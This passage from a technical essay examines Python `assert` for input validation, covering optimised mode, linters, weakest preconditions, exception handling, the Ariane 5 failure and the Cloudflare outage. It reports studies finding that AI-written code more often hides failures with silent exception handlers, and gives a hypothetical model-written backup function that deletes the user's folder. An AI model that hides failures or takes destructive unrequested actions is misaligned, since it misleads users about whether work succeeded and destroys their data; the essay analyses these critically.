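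The premise about bad data follows from the definition of validation. It matters less when a later line would reject the same input, as `math.exp` rejects "b". But relying on that requires knowing how each later line handles each bad value, and `my_exp` shows how easily one goes undetected.

Programmers can sometimes control how their code starts. Someone who is the only user of their own script knows how it is run. A program can also refuse to run in optimised mode, as Trac, a bug-tracking system, did for a while. Ollos, in *Log a warning when interpreter optimization level is nonzero*, proposed this after users found that their pages had lost their headers and footers. Trac then raised an error whenever the optimisation level was above zero, and the developers dropped the check after moving to different software for building pages. Johnson first suggested something similar for Django. It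 would have protected all 89 assertions at once, but it would also have shut out anyone who uses optimised mode to save memory. Another developer objected that Django couldn't add a check for every way users might harm themselves.

Defenders of `assert` like it because it is short and documents itself. An explicit check takes one extra line, which adds up in a function with ten conditions, but even when assertions are on, it lets the programmer choose an exception that the rest of the program expects. *Assert For Runtime Validation*, kenrinzero's catalogue entry on errors in AI-written code, published on a personal website, describes a project whose functions checked responses from another service with assertions. The project's common handler turned validation errors into readable messages but did not catch `AssertionError`.

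The argument therefore holds for nearly all validation, and a model can easily meet the requirement that its checks run by writing them with `if` and `raise`. This doesn't support the other four premises of the larger argument. For example, a cone function that rejects only `r < 0` will accept a radius of zero in either mode, whether the check uses `assert` or `if` and `raise`.

Validating input with `assert` also causes problems for other people. Bite Code's *The best Python feature you cannot use* argues that a team can't safely switch assertions off in production, because some library it depends on may use them for something essential. Otherwise, the team could write as many assertions as it liked without slowing the production code. In the 2013 discussion among Python's developers, Donald Stufft said he had seen more than one codebase that would break completely in optimised mode, which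 switches assertions off. The people who wrote that code didn't know the mode existed.

### How many people use optimised mode?

The three flaws would rarely matter in practice if almost nobody runs Python in optimized mode. Two sources disagree about how common this is, and neither gives data. A participant in *Stop ignoring asserts when running in optimized mode* complained that people scare beginners away from `assert` because of an option that perhaps fewer than 0.01% of Python programmers use. Astral's *assert (S101)*, which documents a rule that flags assertions, describes the same option as common practice in production.

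The best evidence is a collection of personal accounts. In *Does anyone use `-O` or `-OO` or `PYTHONOPTIMIZE=1` in their deployments?*, one of Python's developers asked to hear from people who used the settings, because removing them would simplify Python's own code. Several replied:

- One team runs `-O` by default, after measurements showed that type assertions were slowing down a heavily used loop.
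- The maker of eGenix PyRun, a compact version of Python, regularly uses `-O` for production applications, and found that `-OO` made PyRun about 8% smaller.
- Another team compiles its code with `-OO` to shrink its container images, the packages in which it ships software to servers.
- An engineer who had held four Python jobs had never used the option in three of them. In the fourth, an old product used it in effect, probably to make the source code harder to read.

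The answers show that optimised mode has users but not how many, because the question asked for users and discouraged everyone else from replying. Failures are also evidence of use. In 2018 a release of Pillow, an image library, crashed under `-OO` and affected several other projects whose users had the setting on. In the 2013 discussion, a developer described assertions that compared a company's databases with copies of its partners' systems after every command. Leaving them on in production would have doubled the processing time and network traffic, so the company used `-O`.

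A program can run without its assertions because of a setting someone chose for another program or purpose. Damien, a user of the control software acados, set `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` for one application in a file that his terminal loads every time it opens. When he returned to another project, all its Python scripts crashed, and it took him a long time to find out why. The mod_wsgi page *WSGIPythonOptimize* describes a web server setting that removes assertions from the applications the server runs, though it is off by default. Carl Meyer reported in 2018 that his employer wanted to keep its assertions in production, but had to remove docstrings to save memory, and the option that does this also removes assertions.

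Few installations run in optimised mode, which is a good reason to rank these flaws below ones that affect every installation, but a weaker reason to write new ones. If a library has a million installations and one in 10,000 runs in optimised mode, 100 servers have no check, and an attacker can try the same request on all million. The scoring system accounts for special conditions only roughly. The pysaml2 flaw scores 8.1 because the attack is rated as complex, although the attacker only has to type a password. The same formula gives 9.8 if the attack is rated as simple. GitLab rated the aiohttp attack as simple, even though it also depends on optimised mode.

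### Linters and harmless assertions

A linter searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Bandit's *B101* documents the best-known rule against assertions in Python. Bandit's developers wrote the rule after finding projects that had lost protections in optimised mode. Astral's linter Ruff has the same rule, called S101. Both rules flag every use of `assert`, whatever its condition.

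This produces many false alarms. Python tests normally consist of assertions, and nobody depends on them in production. Many programmers also write `assert isinstance(x, Foo)` to give the type of x to a type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched types before the program runs. Removing that line is harmless if x has that type. The assertion that Bull and Koston left in aiohttp would get the same warning as the pysaml2 password check. OpenStack's version of the documentation rates every match as low severity, which is far too low for a password check and too high for a test.

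kenrinzero reports an extreme case: Bandit found 2,693 assertions in 185 files of a framework that was seven months old and largely written by AI. Most were in test files. The number therefore says little about how often the framework validates data with `assert`, and there is no comparable human project beside it. In another AI-written project on the same list, 17 assertions in nine files outside the tests included some that checked responses from an outside service. A person could review those 17 in a few minutes.

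Most of the unhelpful warnings are easy to remove, because Bandit has a setting that skips test files. For the rest, someone has to find out where each value comes from, which a rule that matches a single word can't do. *Rethinking Python Asserts in SAST* (nocomplexity, 2026), an article by the maker of a Python security scanner, defends the warnings by arguing that a scanner finds only weaknesses, and a reviewer has to determine whether an attacker can exploit them. The article advises programmers who keep an assertion in production code to add a comment explaining why.

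Some projects ban `assert` outside tests instead of reviewing each use. Ansible's *no-assert* requires an `if` statement and an exception instead, and Carl Meyer's employer used a linter to enforce a similar ban. The company replaced `assert` with its own function, which ran more slowly and worked badly with its type checker. Django's case-by-case approach avoids those problems, but it took dozens of comments from developers who knew the code, and they still misjudged the password functions at first. For code that an agent writes and nobody reads closely, a ban is more practical because a linter can enforce it without anyone tracing where each value came from.

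## What a passed check guarantees

An assertion that runs and passes shows only that its condition was true of the program's values at that moment. The argument's second premise, that passing the checks means the code will behave acceptably, requires much more. We can use weakest preconditions to state exactly what is missing.

### Weakest preconditions

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced the *weakest precondition* in 1975. For a piece of code C and a goal Q, the weakest precondition wp(C, Q) describes every starting state from which C is certain to finish with Q true. "Weakest" means least restrictive (Wu, Cao and colleagues, *InvWeaver*, 2026). Any other condition that guarantees Q admits the same starting states or fewer.

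For simple code, one can work out the weakest precondition by starting from the goal and going backwards. At each line that sets a variable, replace that variable in the goal with whatever the line assigns to it. Take the last two lines of the cone function, and suppose the goal is only that the result is greater than zero:

1. The last line returns π × r × l, so π × r × l must be greater than zero before it runs.
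2. The line before it sets l to √(r² + h²), so πr√(r² + h²) must be greater than zero before that line runs.
3. Apart from the limits of computer arithmetic, this is true exactly when r > 0.

The sign of h doesn't matter because h is squared, so the assertion on h is unnecessary for this goal. A stricter goal is that the result is the lateral surface area of a real cone with radius r and height h. Its weakest precondition is r > 0 and h > 0, which is what the assertions check. The acceptable inputs therefore depend on the goal, which isn't stated anywhere in the function.

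Wu and colleagues also give rules for assertions. Combined with the rule for consecutive lines, they yield a formula for each way of treating `assert P; C` when the goal is Q:

| Treatment of the assertion | Weakest precondition |
|---|---|
| Checked | P and wp(C, Q) |
| Ignored | wp(C, Q) |
| Assumed | P implies wp(C, Q) |

If the program checks the assertion, an input succeeds only if it satisfies P and C achieves Q from it. In the formula, a stopped program counts as failing to achieve Q, so adding a check can shrink the set of successful inputs but never enlarge it. If the program ignores the assertion, P has no effect on which inputs succeed.

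The formula for an assumed assertion P has the form "P implies Q", which is true whenever P is false, so every input that breaks the assertion satisfies the formula. This doesn't guarantee anything about what the program does with such an input. In *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs*, Barnett and Leino say that a run that reaches a false assumption ends in "infeasibility", which means that the analysis excludes it as impossible. Such a run can still occur on a real machine, as with the call to `area_at` that reads beyond the end of its list.

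All three formulas contain wp(C, Q), and running the assertion does not establish it. The faulty cone function, which multiplies by h instead of l, gives the wrong area for every real cone. So wp(C, Q) is false for every input, and so are the formulas for a checked and an ignored assertion. The formula for an assumed assertion becomes "P implies false", which is true only for inputs that violate the assertion.

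A passed check justifies trusting the result only if someone has proved that P implies wp(C, Q) for every input, which means proving the Hoare triple {P} C {Q} and that C finishes. Barnett and Leino describe a tool that attempts this proof for Spec#, an extension of C#. The tool adds the precondition at the start of the code as an assumption and the postcondition at the end as an assertion, turns all of this into a logical formula, and passes the formula to a theorem prover.

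Loops make such proofs harder, because substituting backwards through a loop requires knowing how many times it repeats. The proof needs *loop invariants*, conditions that are true before and after every repetition, and no algorithm can find suitable ones for every program. Wu and colleagues use nine for a short sorting function with two loops. In their tool, a language model suggests invariants and a verifier checks them. The tool solved 72 of 82 benchmark problems with several loops.

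### Conditions that are too weak or too strict

An ideal assertion would test exactly wp(C, Q). A weaker condition, such as the cone function's four assertions combined, admits inputs for which C doesn't achieve the goal. Python treats `True` as a whole number equal to 1, so `lateralsurface_cone(True, 4)` passes every check and returns 12.95. A program could make this call by passing a flag for whether the radius is known instead of the radius itself. Infinity also passes, because Python stores it as a decimal number greater than zero, and the function returns infinity as the area.

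The assertions do reject NaN ("not a number"), the value that Python gives for infinity minus infinity. Comparing NaN with a number using `<`, `<=`, `>` or `>=` is always false, so `assert r > 0` fails. But if a programmer replaces the assertion with `if r <= 0: raise ValueError("invalid inputs")`, that comparison is also false, so the check doesn't raise an error and the function returns NaN. Writing the condition as `if not r > 0` rejects NaN, as the assertion does.

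The same four assertions are also too strict. Python's `Fraction(3, 1)` equals 3, but its type is neither `int` nor `float`, so the function rejects it as a radius. With the assertions removed and a height of 4, the function returns the correct 47.12. A radius taken from an `int64` array in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, also fails the check, because Python doesn't count NumPy's `int64` whole numbers as `int`.

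Lim and colleagues had the model o4-mini compare the reference assertions for 542 benchmark tasks with the task descriptions. It judged that 88% matched, and the researchers left the other tasks out of their tests. A model's judgement is a rough measure, but it suggests that even reference assertions are often wrong. Lim and colleagues also acknowledge that assertions that match the description may still be incomplete.

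### Conditions that mean something else

Some conditions look right but test something different. Suppose an agent writes these lines to keep a broken program from going out:

```
assert all(test.passed for test in results), "tests failed"
publish(program)
```

Python's `all` returns `True` if no item is false, so it returns `True` for an empty list. If a bug stops the tests from running, `results` is empty, the assertion passes, and the agent publishes an untested program. The condition `results and all(test.passed for test in results)` would prevent this by also requiring at least one result.

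An assertion that checks whether text contains a number can be both too weak and too strict. A programmer might write `assert text.isdigit()` and then convert the text with `int(text)`. The superscript "²" passes the assertion because Python classes it as a digit, but `int` rejects it with an error. The assertion also rejects "-5", which `int` can convert.

A misplaced pair of parentheses can disable an assertion completely:

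```
assert (r > 0, "invalid inputs")
```

The parentheses turn the condition and the message into a pair of values. Python treats any pair as true, so the assertion passes even for a radius of −3. Python prints a warning about this mistake when it compiles the line but still runs the program. It gives no warning about `assert unit == "cm" or "mm"`, which also always passes. Python reads this as "either the unit is cm, or the text 'mm' is true", and treats any non-empty text as true.

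If P is always true, then "P and wp(C, Q)" is the same as wp(C, Q), so asserting P gives no protection even when assertions are enabled.

### Data that changes after the check

A program may use a value some time after checking it. These two lines withdraw money from an account:

```
assert account.balance >= amount
account.balance -= amount
```

Suppose the balance is 100 and two threads each try to withdraw 80. The first thread checks the balance, and its assertion passes. Before it subtracts the 80, the computer switches to the second thread, whose assertion also passes because the balance is still 100. The first thread then subtracts 80, leaving 20, and the second subtracts another 80, leaving −60. Both assertions were correct when they ran. To prevent this, the programmer can use a *lock*, which makes the second thread wait until the first has finished both the check and the subtraction.

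Files raise the same problem. A program may check that a file is small and harmless, but someone could replace it before the program opens it.

Sometimes the check itself changes the data:

```
radii = map(float, "3 4 5".split())
assert all(r > 0 for r in radii)
print(sum(radii))
```

Here `map` supplies each number only once. The assertion uses up all three, so `sum` has nothing left to add and the program prints 0. In optimised mode, which removes the assertion, it prints the correct total, 12.0.

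### Valid input, wrong result

If a caller swaps the arguments of the cone function and writes `lateralsurface_cone(4, 3)` for a cone of radius 3 and height 4, the function returns 62.83 instead of 47.12. No condition on r and h could catch this, because a cone of radius 4 and height 3 is also possible and the values don't show which cone the caller meant.

The calculation can also fail on inputs the caller intended. With a radius of 1.0 and a height of `1e200` (10²⁰⁰), the correct area is about 3.14 × 10²⁰⁰, which Python can store. But the function first squares the height, and 10⁴⁰⁰ is too large for a `float`, so the square becomes infinity and so does the returned area. No real cone is that tall, but the example shows that wp(C, Q) covers fewer inputs on a computer than in algebra. Using `math.hypot(r, h)` for the slant height gives the correct area because it avoids the oversized intermediate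 value.

A programmer can add an assertion about the result. Since a cone's slant height is always greater than its height, the area must be greater than πrh:

```
assert area > math.pi * r * h
```

This assertion catches the version of the function that multiplies by h, because 37.70 is not greater than 37.70. But it misses the infinite area, which is greater than any finite number. It also rejects a correct result for a cone of radius 1e-9 and height 1, because the computer rounds the slant height to exactly 1. Assertions about results, like assertions about inputs, can therefore be too weak or too strict.

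Even a proof shows only that the code meets the goal someone wrote down. In Wu and colleagues' sorting example, the goal is that the list ends up in ascending order. A function that replaced every number with zero would also meet that goal. To rule this out, the goal would also have to require that the list contain the same numbers as before.

### Harm that no condition mentions

A function can receive a valid input, return the right result and still do damage along the way. Suppose a model receives a request for a backup function and writes this:

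```
def back_up(folder):
    assert os.path.isdir(folder), "no such folder"
    shutil.make_archive(folder, "zip", folder)
    shutil.rmtree(folder)
```

The assertion checks that the folder exists. The next line packs its contents into a zip file, and the last line deletes the folder. The function succeeds if the goal is only to have a complete zip file. But the user wanted a second copy and has lost the original folder, and any program that reads from it will stop working. A stricter assertion about the input wouldn't help, because the user named the right folder.

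Specification languages, which programmers use to describe what code should do, partly solve this problem. The sorting example includes an `assigns` clause, which lists the parts of memory that the function may change, so a verifier can report an error if the function changes anything else. Python's `assert` has no equivalent. A programmer could assert at the end that the folder still exists, but only if they had anticipated that danger, and the assertion would run too late to prevent the deletion.

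### How a check still helps

A check is still useful, mainly because it reduces the number of inputs that the rest of the code must handle correctly. OpenSSF's `my_exp` function accepts only the whole numbers from 1 to 709. A test can try all 709 and compare each result with a trusted table, which amounts to a proof that P implies wp(C, Q) on that machine. Without the check, the test would have to cover every number that Python can store. The cone function accepts too many inputs to test them all, but its check at least lets a reviewer disregard text, zero and negative numbers.

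Checks also reveal faults close to their source. If one bad radius makes the sheet-metal total for a hundred cones too low, someone may notice only weeks later and then have to search all hundred. With the assertion, the program stops at the bad cone, and the error message lists the calls that led there. In *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, Rosenblum (1995) described assertions as a potentially powerful way to detect faults automatically, even in production, and noted that few programmers used them.

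Experiments with deliberately planted faults support this. Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues review several in *Assert Use in GitHub Projects*. In one, Java's built-in checks detected 11% of the faults and assertions detected another 53%. In another, researchers counted the functions between the faulty line and the point where the program detected the error, and found that assertions made the source significantly easier to identify. In a third, adding assertions helped only up to a point, and their quality mattered more than their number.

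### Assertions and defect rates

Planted faults may differ from the ones programmers make by accident, so other researchers have looked at whether real code with more assertions has fewer faults. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball (2006), in *Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality*, studied two Microsoft components whose developers used assertions systematically. Relative to their size, files with more assertions had significantly fewer faults.

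The assertions themselves may explain only part of this. *The Use Of Assertions*, Ganssle's column for engineers, reports that assertions detected 6 to 14% of the bugs found after release. Ganssle found this hard to reconcile with the much larger difference between files, and speculated that programmers who use assertions with discipline also follow other good practices. *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths*, Chang's article from Microsoft Research, reports that the engineers who used assertions productively tended to be well trained and experienced. The research team doubted that forcing everyone to write assertions would work well.

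In 2015 Casalnuovo and colleagues tested the connection on a much larger scale, using 69 popular C and C++ projects, including Linux and Git. They left out test files and counted the bug fixes in the history of each function. They adjusted for the number of lines added and the number of developers, because larger functions and functions edited by many people have more bugs. Each additional assertion was associated with about 8% lower odds that a function had ever needed a bug fix. The effect was statistically significant, but assertions accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation between functions, while the number of developers accounted for about 9%.

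The same team later found a flaw in its method. Its tool had identified functions from a line that Git, the software that records changes to code, prints above each change. When a programmer adds a new function, that line often names the function above it, so the tool counted the new function's assertions as part of the wrong function. In *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same projects with a better tool and a revised method for recognising bug fixes. Each additional assertion now went with about 3% higher odds of a bug fix, instead of lower odds. The effect was again tiny, and the researchers concluded that they had no evidence that assertions outside tests affect defects in general.

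In *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, Kochhar and Lo (2017) applied the original study's method to 185 Java projects. They estimated that the first assertion in a function was associated with 3.2% fewer bugs, and each additional one with 1.3% fewer. In the same analysis, each additional developer was associated with 53% higher odds of a bug fix. They report using the same Git command as the original study, so the same flaw may affect their numbers. Assertions are off by default in Java, so any benefit probably came during development and testing.

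A smaller study, *Assert Use and Defectiveness in Industrial Code* by Counsell, Hall and colleagues, also found no clear benefit in the test code of two telecoms systems. In one system, about 8.7% of functions were defective whether or not they contained assertions. In the other, 13.8% of functions with assertions were defective, compared with 11.2% of those without. Since tests normally consist of assertions, these results have little bearing on input checks.

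These studies are a poor guide to whether an assertion prevents harm, partly because they count bug fixes, which makes assertions look worse than they are in two ways. An assertion that exposes a hidden bug leads to a fix, which then counts against the function that contains it. Programmers also add assertions while they fix bugs. In their first study, Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 changes to Linux and MySQL (a database system) that added assertions and that their tool had labelled as bug fixes. They could relate the assertions to the fix in 48 of them.

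The skill of the people who write assertions has the opposite effect. Even with the corrected tool, Casalnuovo and colleagues found that developers with more experience with a function were more likely to add assertions to it. Such developers probably make fewer mistakes anyway. A model that adds assertions because its instructions require them doesn't gain that experience, so the Microsoft result is weak evidence that the model's code will have fewer bugs.

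## What happens when a check fails

The argument's third premise is that a failed assertion leaves the system in a safe state. Whether it does depends on which code, if any, catches the exception and on what the program had already done when the assertion failed.

### How the exception travels

Suppose a program adds up the sheet metal needed for three cones, and someone has typed the second radius as −3 instead of 3:

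```
def order_size(cones):
    total = 0
    for r, h in cones:
        total += lateralsurface_cone(r, h)
    return total

print(round(order_size([(3, 4), (-3, 4), (3, 4)]), 2))
```

The first call returns 47.12 and the second fails the assertion on r. Python looks for a matching handler inside `lateralsurface_cone`, then around the line in `order_size` that made the call, and exits each function when it finds none. It finds none at the top level either, so it prints the chain of calls with the message "invalid inputs" and ends the program with a failure status. The program never produces a total, so nobody orders the wrong amount of metal from it.

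Now suppose the loop calls this function instead:

```
def safe_area(r, h):
    try:
        return lateralsurface_cone(r, h)
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

In Python, `AssertionError` is a type of `Exception`, so this handler catches it. The assertion rejects the bad radius, but the program still prints 94.25 and exits with a success status. The correct total is 141.37, so the order is a third too small.

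An explicit check that raises a `ValueError` has the same problem, because `ValueError` belongs to the same family. The error can even be easier to miss. A program that reads radii from a file might use `except ValueError` to skip lines that `float` can't convert. If the area calculation is in the same `try` block, the handler also skips negative radii, but it wouldn't catch an `AssertionError`.

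Catching every exception is sometimes reasonable. Web servers commonly do it around each request, so that a failure gives the visitor an error page instead of ending the whole process. `safe_area` is dangerous because it returns 0.0 after an error, which the caller can't distinguish from a real area. Returning `None` would at least have made the addition fail.

### How often model-written code hides errors

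Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, calls a program "failure-truthful" if its output accurately represents whether it succeeded. Parris had noticed coding agents adding silent exception handlers to important code, and wrote a scanner to detect this and similar patterns. Parris ran the scanner on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. It found 263 exception-handling failures in the AI files and 185 in the human files, or 42% more in the AI files. An earlier pilot with 300 files from each group found 61 and 43, also 42% more.

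The comparison has weaknesses. Parris did not match the files by purpose, and a web application has more reason to catch exceptions than a mathematics library. The scanner also flags patterns that may be harmless in context. In Python, the pilot found no difference between AI and human files in serious findings of all kinds, while the larger study found more than twice as many per AI file as per human file. Parris suggests that training may be responsible, because human raters penalise a crash more than a poor answer, but didn't test this.

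*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) measured how common broad exception handlers are in AI-written code, but did not compare models with people. The researchers ran standard code checkers on about 302,600 sets of changes that AI tools had made to public projects. Of the 484,366 issues these changes introduced, 41,374 (8.5%) were overly broad exception handling. Some of these handlers may report the failure properly, because the count is based on how much a handler catches, not what it does afterwards. Across all types of issues the researchers tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

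Models may also make broad handlers harder to avoid. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that several models, including the now outdated Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, often threw the generic `Exception` in Java code instead of a specific type. To handle such an exception, a caller has to catch `Exception`, which also catches unrelated exceptions.

Tests seldom show what a handler does. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that agents had submitted to public projects and people had accepted. In Python, tests missed 81.0% of new lines in error-handling blocks and 82.3% of new lines that raise exceptions. They also missed 63.1% of ordinary assignments, so error handling is only somewhat less tested than other code. The gap in Java is much larger, at 86.0% against 16.1%, but the 86.0% comes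 from just 43 lines. A line like `return 0.0` in a handler can therefore easily enter a project without ever having run.

Asking another model to review the code may not help. The scanner reported 22 failed checks in three files, and when Parris gave those files to a language model, the model passed 17 of the 22. Parris takes this as a sign that models overlook hidden failures, but the scanner may have raised false alarms, and Parris doesn't report a human verdict on each disagreement.

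### Work that is already done

Even if nothing hides the exception, stopping doesn't undo earlier lines. Consider a bank transfer:

```
def deposit(account, amount):
    assert account.is_open, "account closed"
    account.balance += amount

def transfer(source, target, amount):
    source.balance -= amount
    deposit(target, amount)
```

Suppose the source account holds 100, the target account is closed, and someone transfers 80. The first line of `transfer` takes 80 out of the source account. Then the assertion in `deposit` fails, and the 80 is in neither account. If an agent sees the error and runs the transfer again, the source balance falls to −60.

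The assertion runs at the start of `deposit`, before that function has changed anything, but partway through `transfer`. A Hoare triple {P} C {Q} doesn't cover a failed assertion, because Q describes only runs that finish normally. One can add an *exceptional postcondition*, a condition that must be true if the code raises an exception. Here `deposit` would meet the condition that the target balance is unchanged, but `transfer` would not meet the condition that both balances are unchanged, because the source balance has already changed.

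Checking `target.is_open` before subtracting the money fixes this case, unless another thread closes the account in between. A more reliable solution is a database *transaction*, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. With Python's `sqlite3` module, a transfer could look like this, assuming that both functions now update a database:

```
with connection:
    withdraw(connection, source, 80)
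    deposit(connection, target, 80)
```

If an exception leaves the `with` block, the database cancels both changes. But if `deposit` contains an `except Exception` that catches the exception without re-raising it, the block ends normally and the database saves half a transfer. A transaction also can't undo an email that has been sent or cash that a machine has already paid out.

### When an attacker triggers the assertion

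If a program stops on bad input, anyone who can send it bad input can stop it. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues software weaknesses, calls this a "reachable assertion". Its entry *CWE-617* covers assertions that an attacker can trigger and that cause the program to exit or do something else "more severe than necessary". For example, if a server is handling many connections, bad data on one of them can trigger an assertion that cuts off all the others.

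One case on MITRE's list is a language model server that anyone could crash by sending an empty prompt, which triggered an assertion. GCVE's *CWE 617* lists the flaw as CVE-2024-8768. Restarting the server helps only until the next empty prompt, which could come from an attacker or from a bug in a customer's program.

The damage depends on how far the failure spreads. In C, a failed assertion normally ends the whole process, including every request it was handling. In Python, a handler around each request can limit the failure to the person who sent the bad data. MITRE recommends validating user input, so that an empty prompt gets an ordinary error message. Switching assertions off would stop this kind of crash but could expose a program to flaws that appear when the checks don't run, like those in pysaml2 and aiohttp.

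### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was an error in a calculation the rocket no longer needed.

Two identical guidance units measured the rocket's position and movement, one active and one in reserve. Their software came from Ariane 4 and included a function that aligned the unit before launch. The function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, which had been useful on Ariane 4 if the countdown stopped at the last moment but had no purpose on Ariane 5. It converted a value called the horizontal bias into a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large. The events then followed in quick succession:

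1. The conversion raised an exception in the reserve unit, which shut down.
2. Less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data.
4. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.
5. The rocket turned sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself.

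The units followed their specification, which required a unit to report the failure, save the details and shut down its processor after any exception. The Board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, for which shutting down makes sense because the other unit is probably still working. But both units ran the same software on nearly the same data, so a bug that stopped one would stop the other. The Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates, and that an exception stop only the task that raised it wherever possible.

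The programmers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That belief was correct for the horizontal bias on Ariane 4.

### Would a precondition have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that stating the Eiffel precondition `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias` at the start of the conversion function would "probably" have prevented the crash. Testers could have switched on the check and perhaps found the error. More importantly, reviewers would have seen the condition in the code and checked every call against it. Jézéquel and Meyer did not expect the check to run in flight, because processing time was limited.

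Ken Garlington, an engineer who had worked on flight control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters, disagreed. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997) pointed out that the proposed condition was wrong. It applied to a value that was already a whole number, but the rocket failed while converting a decimal number to a whole one. It also accepted every negative value, although one below −32,768 would cause the same failure. Reviewers couldn't easily have found the problem either, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and tests with Ariane 4's flight path would have passed.

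In an earlier version, *LONG DRAFT* (1997), Garlington raised the most important objection to running the check in flight, which was that Jézéquel and Meyer never discussed what the program should do if the check failed. Jézéquel later replied that his paper with Meyer had been less ambitious than Garlington assumed.

Garlington is right that checking the precondition in flight would not have saved the rocket. A failed check would have raised an exception, and the specification required the unit to shut down after any exception. Jézéquel and Meyer have a better case for the precondition as documentation. It would have given reviewers a reason to ask how large the horizontal bias could get on Ariane 5, though they would still have needed the flight data to answer. The Board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault without any assertion.

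In this case, ignoring the error would probably have been safer than detecting it. If the conversion had returned 32,767, a function that no longer served any purpose would have produced a useless number.

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and helps them block bots. On 18 November 2025, a failed check in its software made many of those sites unavailable for about three hours. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet outages, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

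Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. Its software uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the "features", or traits, that the model considers. Cloudflare generates a new file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network. At 11:05 UTC its engineers changed some database permissions, and the query that generates the file began to return duplicates. The software had reserved memory for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, but the new file contained more than 200.

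The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, written in Rust, checked the limit and got an error. The code then called `unwrap()` on the result. `unwrap()` returns the value if an operation succeeded and stops the thread if it failed, so it works like an assertion that nothing went wrong. The thread stopped, and visitors to the affected websites saw an error page.

Some customers were still on the older version, which kept running when it received the same file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use the scores noticed nothing. For most customers this was clearly better than the newer version's failure, and during the outage Cloudflare moved two of its services back to an older version to reduce the damage. But wrong scores are harder to notice than an error page, and a customer who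 blocks bots might have preferred no score to a false one.

Stopping at the failed check didn't make the cause obvious either. At first only some of the database servers produced bad files, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered as good and bad files alternated. The team initially suspected an attack. Engineers stopped distributing new files and put an earlier one in place by hand, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

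The software could have done much the same automatically:

```
def update(current, new):
    if len(new) > 200:
        alert("feature file too large")
        return current
    return new
```

This tests the same limit, but if the new file is too large, the program alerts an engineer and keeps using the old one. Bot detection would have slowly become outdated, which is a small problem over a few hours. Cloudflare's first planned improvement was to check the files it generates itself as strictly as it checks files from users.

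### Stopping or continuing

Programmers call stopping at the first sign of an error *failing fast*, and continuing with a reduced service *graceful degradation*. Once a check has failed, let q be the probability that something is really wrong, and not just that the condition is too strict. Let W be the harm from continuing if something is wrong, and S the harm from stopping. If continuing is harmless when nothing is wrong, stopping is better when

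q × W > S

For the sheet-metal order, W is the loss from buying the wrong amount of metal and S is the effort of correcting a number and rerunning the program, so the program should stop. On Ariane 5, the horizontal bias really was too large for the conversion, so q was close to 1. But W was close to zero because nothing needed the result, and S was the loss of the rocket.

The same reasoning gives different answers for other systems:

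| System | Safer response to a failed check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation that someone can rerun | Stop | A wrong result costs more than a delay |
| Login | Refuse access | Continuing could let in an intruder |
| Bank transfer | Cancel all the changes, then stop | Half a transfer loses money |
| Server with many users | Reject one request and continue | The other users did nothing wrong |
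| Regular update of a settings file | Keep the last good file and raise an alarm | The old settings still work |
| Guidance in flight | Send the best available estimate | The rocket can't stop and wait |

The login case came up in the Cloudflare outage. Most people couldn't log in to applications protected by its Access service, but nobody got in without passing the login check. Although this was inconvenient for staff, it was probably what their employers wanted.

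Continuing after a failed check is also risky, even in flight. Garlington warned that if a guidance unit kept sending estimates after every error, it could hide the hardware faults that the original design was meant to catch. If the main computer receives a plausible but wrong position, nothing prompts it to switch to the reserve unit. The guidance unit should therefore mark the estimate as possibly unreliable, and the receiving program has to act on that warning.

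The values of W and S depend on the system around a function. A model writing the cone function can't determine from a short description whether the result will be used in a homework exercise or by a machine that is cutting metal. Raising an exception is reasonable there because it leaves the decision to the caller. In a larger program, an agent often writes the caller too, and must then decide what to cancel, what to keep running and whom to alert. Adding more assertions to the cone function doesn't help with those decisions.

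## Whether models write input checks

The argument's fourth premise is that the model writes the assertions. In the most direct test, five small open models wrote working programs for most of their tasks, but none of those programs contained an assertion that stopped a bad input. When the prompts described the preconditions and gave examples of bad inputs, the models' programs rejected about half of the bad inputs.

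### Why coding benchmarks don't ask for checks

HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short Python exercises, each with a description and a few tests. A wrong program can easily pass a few tests, so the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more. But software that generates test inputs in bulk also produces invalid ones, such as a cone with a radius of −3. Both extended versions therefore store each task's preconditions as assertions, which the model never sees, and discard any test input that violates one.

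Discarding these inputs is reasonable because a test could not fairly pass one program and fail another for how it handles them. The cone task is to compute an area, and it doesn't specify what should happen when the radius is −3. One program might raise a `ValueError`, another might return `None`, and a third might return −47.12. Under Meyer's contract all three are acceptable, because the caller broke the precondition.

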